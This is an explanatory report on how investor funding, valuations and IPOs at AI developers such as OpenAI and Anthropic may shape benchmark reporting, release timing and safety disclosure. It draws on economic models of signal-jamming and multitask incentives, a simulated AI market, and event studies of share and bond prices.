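# How capital-market incentives shape what AI developers optimize and report

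## How AI developers raise money and what investors can see

Companies that train large AI models pay for computers, electricity and staff long before customers pay them. Google and Meta can cover the gap with money from their older businesses, but younger firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors, who buy shares in the hope that the company will be worth more later. Investors cannot directly see how good or safe a model is, so they rely on test scores, product launches, sales growth and what executives say. A *capital-market incentive* is a reason to act that comes from wanting to raise money, or to increase or defend a company's valuation or share price. Researchers have studied in several ways whether such incentives change what AI developers build and what they report about it.

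### Rounds, valuations and listings

A young company first sells shares privately, in *venture rounds*. In each round, it sells new shares to a small group of funds and firms at a negotiated price, and it holds another round when it needs more money. The company's *valuation* is its implied total value, calculated as the price investors last paid for a share times the number of shares, though nobody has paid that full amount.

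Valuation matters to the existing owners because it determines how much of the company they give up. TMTPost's *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The new shareholders therefore received about 14% of the company (122 ÷ 852). If they had valued the existing business at $365 billion, half the actual $730 billion, the same money would have bought 25% (122 ÷ 487).

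Some of the largest backers are also suppliers. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic (Google reportedly about 14%, according to the website The State of AI), and both sell it computing power. The investment firm InterCapital put Anthropic's commitment to Amazon alone at more than $100 billion over ten years. *Strategic investors* like these earn money from both their stakes and the developer's bills, so they may accept a higher share price than a pension fund would. As suppliers, they probably also know more than other shareholders about how much computing power the developer uses.

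Employees also hold shares as part of their pay, but they cannot sell them on an exchange while the company is private. Companies therefore arrange *employee share sales*, in which outside investors buy shares from staff at an agreed price. The company receives none of the money, but the sale gives the people who train and test the models a direct interest in the valuation.

The last step is an *initial public offering* (IPO), after which anyone can trade the shares on an exchange. In the United States, a company must first file a *prospectus* (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It may submit a draft confidentially and publish later. Anthropic announced such a draft on June 1, and the full text became public in late October. On November 18, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million of them, and existing shareholders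 sold the other 24 million and kept the proceeds, roughly $2 billion.

### Why developers keep coming back

AI developers raise such large sums because of training. A developer uses enormous numbers of specialised chips to produce one model, rivals soon match it, and the next model usually needs more chips. Suppliers also want commitments years ahead. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic therefore owes its suppliers fixed amounts, even though its customers can leave at any time.

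Anthropic had plenty of cash when it listed, but its computing commitments put it under pressure. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and had about $800 billion of computing commitments. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the same half-year. At that rate, revenue would take about 25 years to add up to $800 billion. The contracts make sense only if revenue keeps multiplying or investors continue to provide money.

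OpenAI's need is more immediate. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and OpenAI reduced its target to no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). By early December it had secured about $11 billion of that, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which also cites the *Financial Times*.

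### The position in December 2026

Two American listings, SpaceX and Anthropic, dominate the year, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* gives the sums they raised. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, counts as an AI developer because it absorbed Musk's xAI in February. OpenAI disclosed a draft IPO filing in June, when its valuation was still the $852 billion of its March round, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Google, despite its advertising income, also announced a plan to raise $80 billion for AI, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentions as a threat to Anthropic's lead. The Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public earlier in the year on a far smaller scale.

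| Developer | Status of its shares | Latest large sum | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Listed June 2026 | $75 billion at listing | Market price |
| Anthropic | Listed November 19, 2026 | $81.3 billion at listing | $965 billion in May; about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price |
| OpenAI | Private; announced a confidential draft filing June 8; expects to list in the first half of 2027 | $122 billion in March; now seeking up to $20 billion | $852 billion in March; now seeking $1.25 trillion |
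| Alphabet (Google) | Listed since 2004 | $80 billion planned | Market price |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Pays for AI largely from its existing business | Market price |
| Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | Under $1 billion at listing | Market price |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | Under $1 billion at listing | Market price |

Reported valuations can differ even when the share price is public. The $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic comes from Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The shares then rose 17% on the first day, yet Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower figure for that evening. The two valuations imply share counts of about 18 billion and 13 billion. The smaller count probably leaves out employees' options and loans that will turn into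 shares.

The offering also shows that judgments of success depend on the benchmark. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price above the expected range of $70 to $78, which Krudy takes as a sign of strong demand. Faisal finds the same price disappointing compared with the $2 trillion valuation that people had first expected.

### What investors can and cannot observe

Scores are the most technical of the signals investors see. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, a benchmark might consist of several hundred programming problems, with the share solved as the score. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Both are easy to read and to put on a slide.

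Developers can also influence these measures. After the main training run, they adjust a model by *fine-tuning*, which means further training on chosen examples or feedback. Most of this is ordinary product work. *Targeted fine-tuning* is extra training meant to raise a particular score or usage figure, whether or not the model becomes more useful. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use *selective reporting*, which means running many tests and publishing only the favourable results.

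Investors have two kinds of document on safety, both written by the developer. A *system card* (or model card) describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and is usually published at release. A *safety framework* is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

The rest of what investors see comes from launches, user numbers, executives' statements and revenue. Private companies usually report *run-rate revenue*, also called annualised revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. It is an unaudited projection, and investors have relied on it for very large valuations. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was 20.5 times the $47 billion run-rate the company stated that month. As of September 6, AllMind could find no public document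 with audited figures.

An AI developer's reported revenue can depend on how it counts sales made through cloud companies. In September news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but in October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the gap to these sales. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales like this. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. OpenAI had "grossed up" its figure because investors wanted one comparable with Anthropic's. Landymore is harsher and treats the lower number as an embarrassing retreat. On Mills's account, though, the same sales can produce either total, and outsiders who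 saw only the headline figure could not tell which method had been used.

Private investors see more than the public because companies share figures with them in confidence, but they may still not see much. OpenAI's prospective backers have complained that its finances are opaque, according to Landymore. Professional analysts have also had to guess. In June, the data firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on a five-component scale, but noted that three components depended on disclosures that did not yet exist.

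A prospectus narrows this information gap by providing audited accounts and creating legal liability for false statements. But accounts do not measure a model, and investors do not see how it performs across all the work people will give it, or which test results the developer has withheld. The developer knows more about both and can choose what to disclose. It may know no more than its shareholders about risks that nobody has tested for, and it has some reason not to test for them if a bad finding would delay a launch.

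### Four choices and two links

Capital-market incentives could plausibly bend four choices that a developer makes:

- which benchmark results it publishes;
- when it releases a model;
- what it tunes the model for;
- what it discloses about safety.

To show that capital-market incentives change what AI developers optimize or report, a researcher has to establish two links. First, a signal such as a better score or an earlier launch must bring the company a higher valuation or easier funding from investors than it would otherwise have had. Second, the prospect of that reward must change what the developer publishes, releases, tunes or discloses.

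Investors can react to a decision that wasn't made to influence them. For example, a share price may jump after a launch that engineers scheduled without considering the market. A developer may also try to influence investors and fail, as when a finance team insists on a flattering chart that investors then ignore. Even when investors do reward high benchmark scores, this doesn't necessarily distort development. If a benchmark tracks usefulness well, they are also rewarding useful models. The distortion starts when a developer can raise the score more easily than it can improve the model.

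The October revenue dispute comes close to showing both links at once, since investors reacted to a signal and the company then changed what it told them. Shares across the AI sector fell when the lower figure came out (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). By the next day, OpenAI had responded with a target for annualised revenue (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*). Together with the grossed-up figure, which OpenAI produced because investors were interested in one, this is fair evidence that investors influence how a developer reports its revenue. It is not evidence about models, because revenue figures are mainly for investors, whereas benchmark scores reach everyone.

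### Other reasons to do the same things

That wide audience is the main reason causes are hard to assign. At least five other pressures push developers towards high scores, early releases and reassuring safety reports.

Customers compare models before they buy. PitchBook estimated that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them were paying over $1 million a year. Such buyers also read benchmark tables, and because they can switch, even a developer with no shareholders would want to impress them.

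Competitors put pressure on firms to release models quickly. A firm that holds back a finished model for another month of testing may see a rival launch first, which hurts the firm whether or not it is raising money at the time.

Recruitment works in a similar way, because skilled researchers are scarce and many want to work where the best models are. It is hard to separate from finance, since developers offer recruits shares as part of their pay.

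*Scientific prestige* was an incentive before the AI industry existed. University groups with nothing to sell also like to top leaderboards and tend to write up the experiments that worked.

Governments both buy from AI developers and regulate them. A developer may stress its capabilities to win public contracts, and may publish a safety framework to comply with a law or to prevent one from being passed.

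Investor pressure can also act through these channels. If shareholders want revenue growth and the company pursues customers to provide it, investor and customer pressure combine, and it may be impossible to say clearly which one caused a particular launch. Researchers can still look for signs of investor influence, such as conduct that changes just before a funding round and changes back afterwards. Another sign is a difference in conduct between firms that need outside money and firms that do not, although Google's $80 billion plan makes this comparison less clear than it would have been a few years ago.

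## What economic models and simulations predict

Economic theory predicts both of these signs. Models from the 1980s and early 1990s show why a company that depends on investors might distort its behavior, even when the investors are well informed. They concern profits, factory work and teaching, but the reasoning carries over to benchmark scores and safety tests. Two papers from October 2026 model AI developers directly. All of these results depend on assumptions that may not hold for real developers and investors.

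### Gaming that fools nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers will try to make their figures look better even when investors see through it completely, although many economists have argued that managers then have nothing to gain. Economists call this *signal-jamming*: costly effort to improve what investors observe, even though investors expect it and discount for it.

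A simplified example with a benchmark shows how it works. Suppose a developer publishes one score, made up of the model's true capability, the points gained by gaming (*m*) and luck:

score = capability + *m* + noise

Investors see only a model's test score, which is the sum of its capability and random noise. They know roughly how much capability varies between models and how much noise varies between tests. For each point a score exceeds their expectations, they raise their estimate of capability by *k* points, where *k* is the variance of capability divided by the combined variance of capability and noise. If the variance of capability is 4 and the variance of noise is 1, *k* is 0.8. When a score is 10 points above expectations, investors then raise their estimate of capability by 8 points and attribute the other 2 to noise.

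The manager puts a weight *a* on the share price, which rises with estimated capability. Gaming costs *c·m²*/2, so each extra point costs more than the last. One more point of gaming is worth *a·k* to the manager and costs *c·m*, and the manager stops when the two are equal:

*m* = *a·k*/*c*

With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the manager adds 4 points, at a cost of 0.8.

Investors can do the same calculation, so they subtract 4 points from the score, and on average their estimate is right. The developer has spent 0.8 and gained nothing, but it can't stop gaming because investors will subtract the 4 points either way. If it stopped, it would save 0.8, but investors would underrate its model by 3.2 points (0.8 × 4), and the manager would lose 1.6. Investors can't simply trust the score either, because if they subtracted nothing, the manager could spend 0.8 on gaming and gain 1.6. Stein compares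 the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both prefer to cooperate but neither can rely on the other to do so.

Changing one number at a time shows what makes the problem better or worse:

| Case | *k* | Points of gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| More reliable benchmark (noise variance 0.25) | 0.94 | 4.7 | 1.11 |
| Less reliable benchmark (noise variance 4) | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
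| Manager cares half as much about the share price | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Gaming is twice as expensive | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Developers have more incentive to game a benchmark when investors trust it more, because investors then react more strongly to each point of the score. Making a benchmark less noisy therefore also makes it more rewarding to game, unless gaming becomes harder at the same time.

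The example assumes that investors know how much each developer games, but in practice they would have to guess. Suppose one developer badly needs money (*a* = 0.5) and adds 4 points, while a richer one (*a* = 0.1) adds 0.8. If investors can't tell which is which and subtract the average of 2.4 from both, they overrate the first model by about 1.3 points and underrate the second by as much. Gaming then misleads investors and directs money to the developer that games more.

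### Which developers should feel the most pressure

Stein's own model is about profits. A manager can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for instance by selling an asset too early or cutting back on client service. Outsiders see the profit but not the sacrifice. A manager who cared only about the company's long-run value would never give up more than a dollar plus the normal return to get a dollar now. A manager who also cares about today's share price goes on until

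cost of the last dollar = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

Here *r* is the return that shareholders require, and *π* is the weight managers put on the share price, which the model sets equal to the fraction of their shares they are about to sell. *α* is how much investors raise their forecast of yearly profits when this year's profit rises by a dollar. If *r* is 10%, *π* is 10% and *α* is 0.5, the manager will give up to $1.83 of next year's profit for an extra dollar now. If *π* were zero, the limit would be $1.10. Even a small weight on the share price has a large effect because one good year leads investors to raise their forecasts for all later years.

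The weight *π* rises when a company will soon have to issue new shares. A company with plenty of cash, which Stein calls financial slack, can ignore the market for longer. The model therefore predicts more distortion at OpenAI, which is still trying to complete a funding round, than at Google, and more distortion just before a round than after it. Cash doesn't remove the pressure entirely, because managers and staff who plan to sell their own shares still care about today's price.

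The term *α* is small for start-ups, whose current profits are a poor guide to their future. Stein used this to explain why young biotechnology companies such as Genentech could have high share prices while losing money and spending heavily on research. Young AI developers should avoid the pressure on profits for the same reason. But if their investors rely on benchmark scores or user growth instead, managers have a reason to inflate those.

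The pressure also leads companies to cut mainly the spending that outsiders can't see. According to Stein, they are least likely to cut spending on plant and equipment, since it shows up clearly in the accounts. An AI developer in the same position would keep building data centres and spend less on something like safety testing, because investors would struggle to tell thorough testing from hasty testing.

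The economist Michael Jensen took the opposite view of capital markets in 1986, arguing that managers neglect the long term when they hold too few shares, and that pressure from investors stops them from wasting money on projects they like. In support, he cited a 1985 study by McConnell and Muscarella, who found that share prices outside the oil industry rose when companies announced more investment. This suggests that managers have little reason to cut investment to please the market.

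Stein answers that the price rise fits both theories. Managers who worry too much about the share price approve only projects with unusually high returns, so a project's approval is especially good news. Similarly, if an AI developer's shares rose when it announced a large safety programme, this would not show that it was spending enough on safety. Jensen's argument still has some force, since investors who watch closely can also stop a developer from spending heavily on a hopeless model. Stein accepts that managers' freedom has drawbacks as well as benefits, but doubts that outsiders can cut only the bad projects when they know less than managers do.

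### Effort moves to whatever is measured

Signal-jamming can arise in a company with only one task, but AI developers divide the same researchers and computers among several, which creates another problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays a worker a fixed wage plus a bonus based on measured results. The worker has several tasks, and an hour of effort is equally tiring on any of them.

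With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the worker chooses efforts *t₁* and *t₂* to get the most from

bonus × *t₁* − cost of (*t₁* + *t₂*)

Effort on the second, unmeasured task is extra work that earns the employee nothing. The bonus may make the employee work harder overall, but it also draws effort away from that task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and focus on the basic skills in the tests. Paying for scores could do this damage even if the tests measured arithmetic perfectly, because curiosity would still go unmeasured.

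The best contract may therefore be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when some tasks can be measured well. More generally, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it. This goes further than the usual advice to choose better metrics, because a better measure of one task does not fix the neglect of another.

In an AI company, capability is the measured task and safety is largely the unmeasured one. A high coding score appears on a leaderboard on the day of release, but nothing records an accident that careful testing prevented. The model predicts that if investors reward scores, the company will shift researchers and computing time from safety to capability, even if everyone there values safety.

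This prediction depends on the two kinds of work competing. Some training makes a model both more useful and safer, and in those cases rewarding scores could help safety. Safety is also partly measurable, since developers publish safety scores in their system cards. But rewarding those scores could cause the same problem within safety work, shifting effort from open-ended searches for unknown dangers to whatever the published tests cover.

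Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides a weaker bonus. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, or restrict what workers may do instead of the neglected task. An AI developer could set up a separate safety team on fixed pay, or forbid a launch until certain tests are complete. These remedies work less well when the reward comes from the capital market. No one can set the strength of the stock market's reaction to scores the way an employer can set the size of a bonus. And if members of the safety team own shares, they also gain from a launch that raises the share price.

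### When investors treat silence as bad news

A developer can also influence investors by choosing whether to publish a result at all. A well-known argument implies that this choice should hardly matter. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, reasoned that if a seller can prove good news at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign of bad news, so nearly every seller will disclose. Economists call this *unraveling*.

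Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Each can only publish its true score or stay silent. If they all stay silent, investors assume each scored the average, 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Investors then know that the remaining one scored 10.

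Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that the process stops early if publishing is costly. Suppose it costs each developer the equivalent of 15 points. The top three still publish, but the developer with 30 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 15, less than the 20 that investors assume if it doesn't publish. For an AI developer, publishing safety results might reveal methods to competitors, provide evidence for lawsuits or help people who want to misuse the model.

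Another reason, from Ronald Dye (1985), is that investors may not know whether a seller has any news to hide. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. If those that scored 10 and 30 stay silent, most silent developers are simply untested, and investors' best estimate for a silent developer is about 41, so both low scorers are better off staying silent. A developer that expects a poor result also has less reason to run the test.

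Scores on public benchmarks nearly meet the conditions for unraveling. Anyone with access to a model can run the test, so a missing score is conspicuous and a developer gains little by hiding it. Dangerous-capability tests on an unreleased model are closer to Dye's case, since outsiders often can't tell whether the developer found nothing, found something or never looked. The theory predicts more selective silence about safety than about capability. Customers and regulators can draw the same conclusions from silence as investors, so the theory doesn't predict that investors are the cause.

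### Do managers behave this way?

Surveys suggest that some managers respond to investors as Stein predicted. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites a survey of executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) as evidence that firms forgo profitable investments to meet earnings targets. It also cites Poterba and Summers (1995), who found that companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital would justify. This matches the formula above, in which managers under pressure turn down worthwhile projects.

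An older survey suggests that executives' goals depend partly on the financial system. Abegglen and Stalk (1985), whom Stein cites, discussed the goals of executives at about 500 large American and Japanese companies. Of nine objectives, the Americans ranked a rising share price second and the Japanese ranked it last. Abegglen and Stalk attributed the difference partly to Japan's insider-dominated boards, which made hostile takeovers less likely.

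Stein also describes a company whose investment fell after a change in reporting rules. Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary, and it did not have to include their losses in its own profits until a new accounting standard required it to in 1985. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while the company's in-house research budget kept growing. Stein calls the case only suggestive, since other causes could explain the drop at a single company.

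All of this evidence is about profits, so it makes score-gaming at AI companies plausible but doesn't show that it happens. Executives may also exaggerate the pressure from the stock market. Jensen considers their complaints about it self-serving, because managers want to be free to spend as they like.

### A simulated market for AI models

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmark scores, customers and funding affect one another. Six fictional AI developers compete for 51 customer segments over 40 monthly rounds. Venture capital firms, corporations, governments and foundations fund them. An evaluator starts with four benchmarks and adds nine more, and the simulation also includes a regulator and a media outlet. In one version, all decisions follow fixed rules, while in the other, language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the developers,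 the funders and the regulator.

In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, every AI model has a true level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus some noise. Developers don't know the exact weights, but they adjust their guesses when a score surprises them. They divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Published scores can rise but never fall, an assumption meant to represent how developers report results in public.

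When fixed rules control the funders, scores affect funding indirectly. Customers choose partly by the leaderboard, so a developer with high scores gains market share. Venture capital firms then favour developers with growing market share, good press and few safety incidents, while corporate funders consider the size of the share instead of its growth. The funding adds to the developer's budget for the next month and pays for research that raises its scores again, though quadrupling the budget only about doubles progress. When language models act as the funders, their input includes the leaderboard itself, with the change in each developer's score over the last one and two months.

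Chasing scores does not serve customers well in this market, because the benchmarks reward a different mix of abilities from the one customers need:

| Ability | Average weight in the 13 benchmarks | Weight in customers' needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.18 at the start |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.13 at the start |
| Communication | 0.17 | 0.27 at the start, 0.20 by the end |
| Safety | 0.15 | 0.16 at the start, 0.22 by the end |

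Customers' needs change because organisations, which care more about safety, make up a growing share of the market. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues subtract customers' satisfaction from the published score, giving the most weight to customers whose needs resemble what the benchmark covers. A positive difference means that the score overstates those customers' satisfaction.

The main experiment compared public benchmarks with benchmarks that had private test questions. In the simple signal-jamming model, private questions should help because they make gaming harder. In the simulation, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. It widened on these three in all ten pairs of runs with language models. With fixed rules, it narrowed on 9 of the 13.

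The public version of Clinical Reasoning puts 65% of its weight on knowledge and 20% on reasoning. The private questions shift some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning. Developers are stronger in reasoning because the benchmarks as a group reward it more. If a model rates 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge, moving a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by 0.02, although the model hasn't changed and doctors find it no more useful.

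The simulation represents private questions as a change in these weights. Dave and colleagues wrote the new weights by hand, and which benchmarks get worse depends on those weights and on the other benchmarks in the set. When they added a test of specialist knowledge at the start of the rule-based runs, the gaps for Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never widened. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, the result changed for four of the 13 benchmarks.

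Private questions also had little effect on what the simulated developers built. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well scores reflect quality, and provides little evidence about whether developers tune their models differently when the questions are private.

The simulation can't show that capital markets distort development, because its designers assumed the main links between the two. They list capital's response to scores and sentiment as an assumption without direct empirical support. They also fixed at 0.80 the weight that every developer gives to benchmarks, as opposed to customers' needs, when directing its research. Developers therefore can't raise this weight to impress funders when they are short of money, or lower it when they have plenty. When language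 models play the developers, they can choose which benchmarks to prioritise, but the weight stays at 0.80.

Dave and colleagues tried removing the funders, the experiment closest to the question of what investors change. The effects on market concentration were small or changed direction between runs, so the team drew no conclusion. Removing funders also removes their money, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of investors caring about scores. Isolating it would require comparing two groups of funders with equal budgets, only one of which rewards scores, and letting developers respond.

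Another small experiment let developers pay the evaluator for early information about new benchmarks and for extra attempts at each benchmark, with only the best attempt counting. In both pairs of runs with language models, the average gap between scores and satisfaction widened, by 0.011 and 0.008. One would expect this if money can buy better scores, but two pairs are too few to establish the effect. The market became less concentrated in these runs and, on average, more concentrated in the rule-based runs, but neither change was statistically reliable.

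The simulation also leaves out much of how AI developers raise money, including stock market listings and deals in which a cloud company pays for its stake in computing credits. The evaluator scores every developer every month, so the developers cannot rush or delay a launch.

### Safety spending without investors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market with no investors, which makes it a useful comparison. One AI developer supplies a model to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot, and it might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency would then lose money or reputation, but the developer would not.

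The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each business over the price of access. Each business can add its own safety training before the businesses compete for customers. More training reduces the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. The developer's training helps every business but suits each one less well than training on that business's own data.

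Tsoy finds that the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a business's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, whose losses partly offset its gain. For example, suppose five businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then put safety training about 53% above the most profitable level for the industry, provided that the businesses do some of the training themselves.

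In the same example, the businesses still spend slightly less on safety than would be best if customers' gains from cheaper and better products counted as well. Even that standard leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The developer may invest too little, because it pays for all of its training but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and has to do four times the training to double the benefit to the businesses. If the businesses also train the model themselves, the developer does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. It does even less if it charges by use. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so they make no such deal.

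An AI developer can therefore neglect safety because of how it bargains with customers, even without pressure from shareholders. A researcher who finds too little safety testing at a real company can't conclude from that alone that capital markets caused it. Adding investors to the model could make the shortfall larger if they reward quick growth, or smaller if they fear the cost of a later accident.

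Tsoy's results also depend on assumptions chosen to keep the mathematics manageable. These are that the businesses are identical, that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, and that access to AI gives no business enough of an advantage to drive out the others. The economic model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice and offensive answers, but excludes catastrophic risks. Its main version has only one developer, so it also leaves out the pressure to launch before a rival.

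## Event studies of how markets react to AI news

Dave and colleagues had to assume that funders respond to scores and sentiment. Researchers can test this assumption with share and bond prices, which change within minutes when investors learn something that matters to them. An *event study* estimates the effect of news by comparing how a price moved around the time of the news with how it would have been expected to move otherwise. If investors reward launches and high scores, prices should rise when these appear.

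Researchers have mostly studied how AI news affects the prices of assets such as government bonds and shares in chipmakers and large technology companies. They have rarely used the developers' own shares, the obvious test, because OpenAI has never been listed and Anthropic and xAI were private until 2026.

### How the method works

A researcher first picks an *estimation window*, a period of ordinary trading before the news, often about 120 trading days. The share's daily returns in that period show how it usually moves with the market:

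expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. If β is 1.2, the share typically falls by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. The researcher then calculates an *abnormal return* for each day around the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Adding up a share's abnormal returns over several days gives its *cumulative abnormal return*. Finally, researchers check whether this total is large compared with the share's usual ups and downs.

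Alphabet, Google's parent company, provides an example. In February 2023, Google promoted its new chatbot, Bard, with a demonstration that contained a mistake. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. On February 8, Alphabet's shares fell from $108 to about $99 by midday, or nearly 8%, according to Fortune (2023). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1.1% that day. With an α of zero and a β of 1.2, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, the calculation is:

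- expected return: 0 + 1.2 × (−1.1%) = −1.3%
- abnormal return: −8% − (−1.3%) = −6.7%

Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023) put Alphabet's one-day loss in market value at $100 billion, of which about $84 billion would be abnormal. If Alphabet's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, the abnormal fall was about four standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance.

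The cause of the fall is harder to establish. Google also held an event in Paris that day that disappointed investors, according to Inquirer. TechCentral reported that Microsoft's shares rose by about 3%, so investors may have been reassessing which company would win in search. It also quoted an analyst who called Google's announcement rushed. The date investors learned of the mistake is uncertain too, because Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error* reproduces a public correction from February 7, the day before the shares fell. Alphabet's abnormal return covers everything investors learned about the company that day. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* treats abnormal returns as descriptions that do not establish a cause by themselves.

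The Bard case still suggests that a public demonstration can matter a lot to investors. That gives developers a reason to check their demonstrations carefully, which is much easier than making the model more accurate.

### Bond yields around model releases

Studying many events reduces the effect of unrelated news, which should push prices up about as often as down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied this idea to US government bonds. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The payments on these bonds don't depend on any AI company's profits, so a change in yields around a release suggests investors have changed their minds about the economy as a whole.

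The first part of the study covers releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Fifteen release dates had a full window of data, from 15 trading days before the release to 15 trading days after. For each one, Andrews and Farboodi measured how far yields had moved since the start of that window, then took the median. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. The fall began a few days before the release and lasted until the end of the window.

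The usual statistical formulas are unreliable with so few events, so the study uses a *permutation test*. The test picks 15 dates at random from the same two years, calculates the median change around them, and repeats this 5,000 times. If AI releases have no effect, the real dates should look like another random set. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the real one, so a low p-value is evidence of an effect.

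| Time until the bond is repaid | p-value for the direction of the change | p-value for its size, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 10 years | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 30 years | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The right-hand column shows that yields fell unusually often around releases, but the moves were not unusually large. This surprised Andrews and Farboodi, who had expected large moves in both directions because some releases should impress investors and others disappoint them.

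The test assumes that release dates are as good as random. This could fail if developers timed launches around market conditions, or if other important news arrived at the same time. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Such overlaps can matter a lot in a small sample. In a Harvard student project, Zheng, Chung and colleagues found falls in yields of up to 0.51 percentage points around early AI announcements, but noted that some of these coincided with the bank's collapse and with news from the Federal Reserve. Andrews and Farboodi's result held when any single date was removed, and in comparisons with dates of inflation reports and government bond auctions. It was weaker for 2024 alone, when the fall was no longer statistically significant by the end of the window.

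In a July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering four developers but not DeepSeek. They also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.007 for those 17 dates and 0.98 for the other 13.

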